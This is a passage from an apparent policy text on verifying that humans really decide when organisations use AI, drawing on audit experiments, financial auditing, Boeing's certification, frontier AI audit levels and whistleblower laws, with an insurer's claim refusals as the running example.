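Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit deters theft. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a road under a national programme that typically gave a village about $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. After the villages had received their budgets but before they started building, Olken randomly chose subdistricts where all 283 study villages learned that they would definitely be audited. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% risk.

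To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the amount the village reported spending. Some sand blows away or sinks into the ground even when nobody steals any, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

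In the villages with the usual risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit, a difference of almost a third. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than the others. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections by the auditors. The size of the effect is less certain. One statistical method gave an estimate of only 4.8 percentage points for the roads alone, which could have been due to chance. The result was stronger when Olken included related works such as drains and walls.

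Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and hardly ever proof of theft that could support a prosecution. Even a certain audit therefore left punishment far from certain, just as checking every claim at the insurer wouldn't expose every rubber-stamped decision. Stronger consequences seemed to help, as Olken estimated that the audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. The procedural findings were still useful, because villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist tended to have less money missing.

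Some officials may have switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't examine. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the average for all households was 30%. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism. Similarly, an insurer whose refusals are audited might have doctors decide each one properly while software delays expensive claims.

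Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. Hundreds were invited to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which increased attendance but had little effect on total losses. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have favoured villagers who supported the project when they handed out the forms.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit at a much lower cost, but the experiment didn't test intermediate rates. It also lasted only one round of construction. Over several years, village officials might get to know the auditors and find it easier to bribe them, so Olken suggests rotating auditors frequently.

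## Choosing and supervising auditors: what financial auditing teaches

Checking an organisation this thoroughly takes more people than most regulators have. Reading 998 of the insurer's claims takes about 330 hours. Mapping the process, interviewing doctors and planting test files take more time, and the regulator may supervise dozens of insurers. The regulator could instead require each insurer to hire an outside auditor, and then check the auditors' work. Stock-market regulators have relied on this arrangement for decades, so there is a long record of how it works and fails.

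### How an audit of internal controls works

A company's managers write its financial statements, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. The auditor looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to influence an investor. The auditor works out which figures are most likely to be wrong, tests the company's safeguards and compares the figures with outside evidence, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance. A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not a guarantee.

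An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but has no outsider who can confirm that a doctor thought about a claim. A closer model for checking a delegation limit is the audit of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring two people to approve every large payment. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on whether those controls work.

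One of the insurer's most important controls is that the letter printer cannot print a refusal without the hash of a doctor's decision. An auditor following the approach of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, would test this control roughly as follows.

1. **Find the controls that matter.** The auditor starts from what could go wrong, here a refusal that no doctor decided, and lists the controls that should prevent it.
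2. **Follow a case through.** The auditor traces a claim from arrival to letter, as the regulator's inspectors would.
3. **Test the design.** The auditor asks whether the control would prevent automatic refusals if it worked as intended. It wouldn't if the printer also accepted hashes from a clerk's account.
4. **Test the operation.** The auditor examines a sample of refusals and tries to print one without a hash. Asking the staff whether the control works is not enough.
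5. **Judge the failures.** A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement slipping through. If the auditor finds even one, the opinion must be that the controls are not effective.

The American opinion on controls applies only to the last day of the company's financial year. An insurer audited on that basis could let the AI decide claims until autumn and restore proper review by December, so its regulator would need to change the model to require an opinion that covers the whole year.

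Financial auditors also face rubber-stamping, because many controls consist of a manager who reads a report and signs it. In a 2013 alert, the PCAOB warned auditors that a signature by itself is little or no evidence that such a review works. They should find out what the manager was looking for and how anything unusual was followed up. The insurer's auditor could examine the doctors' reviews in the same way, using their provisional decisions and their reasons for overruling drafts.

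Even so, these audits miss many problems. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and turned out to have had weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. Outside audits also uncover far fewer frauds than tips do. A clean opinion on the insurer's controls would be useful, but the regulator shouldn't treat it as proof that the controls work.

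### Enron and the supervision of auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after Enron, an energy-trading company that had kept large debts off its balance sheet, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work, so it risked losing a lot of income if it challenged Enron's accounts. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

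Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves through audit firms' reviews of one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to step aside after five years. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its managers, now hires the auditor, but the company still pays.

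### What the PCAOB's inspectors find

The PCAOB's inspectors re-examine a selection of audits and report those in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. At the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. In 2025 it fell to 8%. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG.

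Smaller firms do much worse. The next two in size, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that in 2024 the inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined, and in about half of the audits they examined by eight mid-sized firms. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and it found faults in 66% of those it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

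A deficiency means that the auditor's opinion lacked support, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to its managers or books. The insurer's regulator could do better, since it can reopen the claims.

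The rates also don't describe audits in general. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected in 2025, the PCAOB chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, while a special team picked four for particular topics. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. The 12 random audits all passed, but by the formula used for the insurer's claims, a sample that small would pass about 5% of the time even if 22% of the firm's audits were deficient.

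An auditor can work hard and still miss the important control. In one of the three deficient audits, Deloitte did not identify and test any controls over the accuracy of the prices a consumer-goods company used to record revenue in certain business units. An auditor of the insurer could make a similar mistake by testing thousands of hashes from the main claims system but overlooking a contractor that refuses claims through its own system.

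The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that auditors improved so quickly. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Kramer puts the chance that luck explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, though this calculation can't rule out that inspectors changed which audits they picked. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

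Kramer suspects that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget is down by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Audit firms see a draft of each inspection report and can ask the board to change it, then ask the SEC to review the final version. These exchanges are confidential, so Kramer concedes that any explanation for the lower rates is speculative. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body with an interest in the answer, attributes them to "meaningful progress" by the firms.

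Supervisors also need access to the auditors' work. Chinese authorities blocked the PCAOB's inspections in China for years. A supervisor of the insurer's auditors should be able to see everything the auditors saw. It should also publish how it chose the audits it inspected and list any finding it dropped after an audit firm objected, so that outsiders could judge whether better inspection results came from better auditing or more lenient inspection.

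### When the inspected organisation picks and pays

An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client to a rival who would have reported fewer, so the wish to keep a contract can bias an audit even without a bribe. Reputation gives auditors a reason to report problems, because an audit firm suffers when bad accounts come to light, as EY did after the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard. But a false balance sheet tends to come out when the company runs out of money. An insurer can rubber-stamp refusals for years without a financial collapse that would expose the practice, so reputation is likely to protect a delegation limit less well.

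The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. At 240 of them, managers continued to choose and pay their auditors. At the other 233, picked at random, the rules changed in several ways:

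- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random selection of plants to repeat some of the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it broke the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them.

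Honest reports then led the plants to cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to how widely plants differ. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to penalise.

Because the experiment introduced the new rules together, it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. Critics of random assignment can also argue that an organisation knows best which auditor has the right skills. A regulator can address this by drawing only from a list of qualified firms. Critics can argue, too, that an auditor who stays for years learns where to look, which a regulator can address by assigning a firm for three years instead of one.

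In the insurer's case, the regulator could collect a fixed fee, draw an auditor at random from its list and re-examine a random fifth of the claims that the auditor checked. Suppose an honest auditor would flag 30 of the 998 sampled claims, but this one reports none to avoid trouble. The regulator would miss all 30 only about 0.1% of the time (0.8 to the 30th power). If the auditor hid only five suspicious claims, the regulator would miss all of them about a third of the time.

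Back-checks are easier at the insurer in one respect, because a sealed claim file doesn't change from day to day as a chimney's emissions do, so a second examiner sees what the first one saw. But two honest examiners may disagree about whether a doctor exercised judgment, since their findings aren't numbers like the readings from a filter. The regulator should therefore back-check the facts first, such as which documents the doctor opened, and treat disagreements about judgment as a reason to interview the doctor.

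### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

An inspected organisation has even more influence if its own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

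The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software in two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of the software and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

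Defenders of the system point out that the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to certify every component, and that flying became very safe while manufacturers did much of this work. Congress seems to have partly agreed. In December 2020 it kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

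The insurer's own compliance staff could similarly do much of the routine checking, because they know the software and are there every day. But the FAA's experience suggests that the regulator should receive their findings at the same time as their managers. The regulator should also reserve the most important decisions, including which claims to sample, for itself or an independent auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

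Two auditors can both report finding no violations, even if one spent a week reading policies and the other spent a year inside the organisation. An assurance level is a stated grade of how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, given the auditor's access and methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Several of the group work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

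| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one AI system from outside; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic safety failures | The company's statements are true |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's inner workings; repeats some of the company's tests; reads decision records; interviews staff in several departments | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | The areas examined are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors |
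| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models; authority to examine anything; constant monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

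Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They guessed that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Only level 4 is meant to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that even at level 3, someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on the audit when the stakes were very high. They modelled level 4 on arms control, with agreements between the United States and China in mind.

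The levels also set rules on auditors' independence, which get stricter at higher levels. At level 1, auditors make standard disclosures of their conflicts of interest. At level 2, people who move between the company and the auditor must wait before working on the audit, and the auditor can't depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, auditors start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. From level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would also like a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

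### Where an audit of a delegation limit would fall

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for misuse of AI, unintended AI behaviour, weak information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They deliberately leave out structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably be left out too. Although the levels omit these risks and were not written for organisations that only use AI, such as an insurer's claims office, much of the way they grade evidence also applies to such organisations.

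An auditor who reads the insurer's review policy and interviews the head of claims provides something like level 1. This audit would probably have missed a practice like Cigna's, because the procedure required a doctor's signature and doctors did sign. An auditor who spends months at the insurer, draws claims at random, compares review times with the payroll and interviews the doctors provides roughly level 2. If the second audit cost $1 million, that would be about 5% of what the insurer pays its 83 doctors, assuming each costs $250,000 a year.

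The insurer's limit also makes some features of the top levels possible now. The regulator's server holds hashes that the insurer can't change, test files arrive throughout the year, and inspectors can visit without notice. The obstacles to levels 3 and 4 at AI developers are mostly technical, such as accounting for all of a company's computing, and they matter much less in a claims office.

Level 4 would still be out of reach, and better technology wouldn't change that. Hardware checks might one day prove that a developer did no secret training, because training leaves physical traces, but well-disguised rubber-stamping may leave none. If the doctors and managers all kept up the pretence, an audit might never expose them.

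An honest auditor of the insurer would therefore claim level 2, list the stronger methods used, and state the assumption that the doctors and managers weren't colluding. That may be enough when the regulator has legal powers and the company has thousands of employees who might talk. But a state that wanted to know whether a rival's army let software choose its targets would need level 4, and would be unlikely to get even the access that level 2 requires.

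### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Outside audits of AI companies are about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. Large listed companies already use a similar structure for their accounts.

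The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines either. In early December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

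The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary also from the audit industry, argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have an obvious commercial interest, but the gap is real, and Congress tried to close the same gap after Enron.

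Without such rules, a company can choose its own evaluator, as Anthropic did in September when it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator that would work inside the company. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared or government fund, but said that neither existed yet. The Gujarat experiment supports paying evaluators from such a fund, and one shared by six wealthy companies shouldn't be difficult to set up.

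In October, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees are involved, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Brundage and colleagues had counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits at level 1. Employee-like access could support a higher level, though readers will have to trust that any removed findings didn't affect the conclusion. METR could state how many findings it removed and whether it objected, which would help readers judge this.

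Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. It is one of several state laws inspired by California's SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them.

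Both the accord and the Illinois law concern how developers control the risks of their own models. Suppose the insurer buys its model from one of the six signatories. The developer's auditor might confirm that the company tests the model for hacking skills and guards it against theft. But the auditor would have no reason to visit the insurer, so the report would not show whether 83 doctors or one clerk decided the claims. To find that out, a legislature would have to require an audit of the insurer.

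## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report violations

Even a compulsory audit of the insurer would depend on its doctors and managers not pretending together that claims are properly reviewed. If they are pretending, the regulator will probably find out only when one of them reports it. The sealed record of the knee claim may show ten minutes of review and a sensible reason for the decision, but only Doctor 37 knows whether those ten minutes were spent reading the scan report.

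### Who would know about a breach

The doctors who review claims know the most, but a doctor who has clicked through thousands of drafts would have to admit doing so to report the practice. Their managers know the real targets and what happened to the last doctor who overruled too many drafts. The engineers who maintain the case-handling software know its approval defaults, such as whether the "agree" box is ticked when a claim opens. They would also know about any script that opens every document to make the log look right. Suppliers may see evidence too, such as a printing contractor who notices a whole day's refusal letters arriving within a minute.

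Each insider often sees only part of a violation. For example, the engineer who sets the default may assume that the doctors read the files on another screen. A precisely worded limit makes reporting easier because people can compare their part of the process with it. Cigna's staff had no such rule for PxDx, which some of them considered a legal grey zone.

### Who exposes fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud in 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal auditors 15% and external auditors only 2%, even though external auditors had examined the accounts of 83% of the victims. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed nearly a quarter of all frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers, suppliers and people who didn't give their names.

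The comparison is a little unfair to external auditors, who look for errors large enough to matter to investors. The median fraud in the survey cost $104,000, which is trivial in a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors found were typically more than twice as large as those that tips exposed. The sample also isn't random, because any certified examiner could answer the survey and each described the largest case they had recently finished investigating. It also excludes frauds that nobody detected.

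A more serious problem with applying the survey to delegation limits is that it covers only frauds that people commit against their own employer. A company usually wants to know if an employee is stealing from it. An insurer has less reason to welcome a doctor's report that it lets AI decide claims, because the practice saves it money.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In most of them, managers misled investors or customers, which is closer to the doctor's situation. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, while the SEC exposed 6.6%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). In a 2007 draft with slightly different figures, Dyck and colleagues credited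 employees with 19% of the cases and auditors with 14%. Insiders therefore still matter when the company itself is the wrongdoer, but their lead over auditors is much smaller than in the fraud examiners' survey.

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that speaking up had led to them losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. These qui tam suits are especially common in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in industries where such suits were not available. They also found that the rewards did not increase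 frivolous suits. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes their conclusion that employees without access to a reward "seem to lose from whistle blowing".

This isn't an experiment, however, and health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, many nurses and billing clerks can see when a bill doesn't match the treatment. The study also had few health-care cases and could include only frauds that became public, all of them before Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes later research by Heemin Lee suggesting that laws of this kind can also deter companies from committing fraud.

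### Protection and a safe way to report

A law that protects the insurer's doctors should forbid the company from dismissing, demoting or suing anyone for an honest report, even if the report is mistaken. It should also cover former staff and contractors, and override confidentiality clauses in contracts and severance agreements.

The law must also protect people who first raise the problem inside the company. In the fraud examiners' survey, whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the SEC's reward programme and forbade retaliation. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling a manager, but before reporting to the SEC, has to rely on an older, weaker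 law.

A formal reporting channel seems to help. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with one and 17 months at organisations without. The channel may not account for the whole difference, because better-run organisations may be more likely to have one. Somebody also has to read the reports, as the failure of New York City's hotline for complaints about hiring software showed.

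Leaving an insider's name off a report may not hide who made it. If only two engineers know about a default setting, the insurer will quickly work out who reported it. The regulator could disguise the report by adding the suspicious claims to its weekly random draw, so that the insurer sees an ordinary request for files. The regulator would then have to leave those claims out when estimating the overall rate of violations, because it didn't pick them at random.

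### Rewards, false claims and secrets

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known programme for rewarding whistleblowers. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people qualify if they volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays 30%. The awards come from a fund financed by sanctions on wrongdoers, so victims don't bear the cost.

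Whistleblower award totals vary widely from year to year. The SEC awarded $600 million to 68 people in fiscal year 2023 and $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). In the year to September 2026, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). A few people receive most of the money. By August, three awards made up nearly 90% of that year's total.

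Rewards also depend on how vigorously the regulator pursues companies. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the sums it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline. An employee deciding whether to risk a career by reporting can't know what the agency's priorities will be when the case ends.

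A reward set as a share of the penalty could be too small to persuade a doctor at the insurer to report. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of $219,000 was enough to make rubber-stamping 1% of claims unprofitable if the regulator made 998 checks. The largest reward, 30% of that penalty, would be about $66,000. Suppose a doctor who earns $200,000 a year expects a 25% chance of losing a year's pay after reporting and a 50% chance that the regulator confirms the report. The expected loss is $50,000 and the expected reward is about $33,000, so a doctor who cared only about money would keep quiet. A fixed minimum reward, such as a year's pay, would make the expected reward larger than the expected loss. The regulator could pay it from a fund of fines collected from all insurers.

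Large rewards can cause problems. An employee may delay reporting so that the violation, and therefore the penalty, grows. In fiscal 2025, SEC staff reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in or profited from the misconduct. Reducing an award seems better than refusing it in such cases. The best witness to rubber-stamping is a doctor who did it on a manager's orders, and that doctor will not report it if the law treats them like the manager.

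Someone also has to sort through the tips. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who submits three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm an allegation independently. The insurer's regulator is well placed to do this. If a report gives the doctor's name, the date and the claim numbers, an inspector can compare it with the sealed records and the payroll, and interview the doctor.

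Reports can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the violation. A doctor who emails 50 patients' files to the regulator may be breaking medical confidentiality. The regulator already holds a hash for each claim, so the doctor only has to send the claim numbers. The regulator can then demand the files from the insurer through its usual procedure.

### Routine private visits to the verifier

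A state that is hiding a violation may punish employees who speak and may also stop their messages from getting out. Encrypted email doesn't help an engineer who works under a camera or on a computer with spyware. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the inspected organisation regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. These employees all go, whether or not they have anything to report, and stay for the same length of time, so the visits don't reveal who made a report.

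Some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would mostly involve people in the most relevant jobs. The organisation might leave out anyone who knew too much, or send actors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier compare the list with research publications and social media, and question visitors to check that they know what their jobs require. An actor could also reveal the deception.

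During the visit, the verifier would ask the employee to check what the organisation has declared. Someone who knows of no violation may still know that a declaration is false. For example, an engineer might read that a group of chips was used for one project in March and remember using them for another. The information would be on a computer in a room where representatives of both sides could watch the employee but not see the screen, to keep the organisation's secrets from the verifier. The verifier would take away only a hash, to confirm that the employee saw the same declaration the organisation made elsewhere.

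Both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. If the verifier pressed for trade secrets anyway, the employees could tell their employer.

This idea would work well at the insurer. The doctor named in a record can often tell whether it was true when the company made it, which a hash can't show. The regulator could invite Doctor 37 to its office and show the doctor a summary: "You decided 960 claims in October and spent nine minutes on each." A doctor who had been on leave for half of October would see at once that a clerk must have used the account. Two one-hour visits a year for each of the 83 doctors would take 166 hours, about one month's work for one doctor.

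Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple, well precedented and ready to use, and think they would also help expose attempts to cheat the technical checks. But they say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An organisation might divide up the work so that only a few trusted people understand it, and all of them might lie. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also recommend regular in-person meetings, an idea they credit to Baker. The two ways they list to evade whistleblowers are secrecy and keeping the organisation small.

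### Whom AI whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees of companies that develop the most powerful models, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities about violations of the law or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

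SB 53 would usually not cover a breach of a delegation limit. It might if a large developer's published safety framework promised that a person would decide whether to release a model and the company let an AI system decide instead, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. SB 53 doesn't protect the insurer's doctors, who only use AI. They can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older and more general law. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 1120's rule that clinicians must decide medical necessity.

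The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Since the bill mentions use, it appears to cover staff at an insurer as well as a developer. But SB 1120 is a state law, so a doctor reporting a breach of it would have to argue that the refusals endangered public health. The case would be easier to make for private plans under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, because federal rules already require a clinician to review their medical refusals. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

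The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of AI Act violations. But the Office mainly supervises developers of general-purpose models, so a report about the welfare agency should normally go to a national regulator. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers public and private employers, and also protects contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

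The directive therefore protects staff of organisations that use AI. But the AI Act's duty of human oversight for systems like the agency's won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no breach of it to report yet. An official could instead report a violation of the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, because the directive also covers data protection.

Soldiers have much less protection. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. An officer who told a foreign inspector that software was choosing targets could go to prison. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to require its members to legalise such reports, and people might still doubt that their government would keep that promise.

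These AI laws reduce what an insider stands to lose by reporting a violation, but unlike the SEC's programme, none of them offers a reward.

### The chance that someone reports

Suppose that k people know about a violation and that each has a 3% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. By the same reasoning as for random checks of claims, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.97^k

If each insider independently has a 3% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 95% with 100 insiders but only 14% with five. The 3% is an illustration, because nobody knows how likely an insider is to report a breached delegation limit.

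The formula's most doubtful assumption is that insiders act independently. People in the same office work under the same managers and hear what happened to the last person who complained. If the insurer dismisses one doctor for speaking up, the others become more cautious. Each may also expect someone else to report. An organisation that plans to cheat can also choose people for their loyalty.

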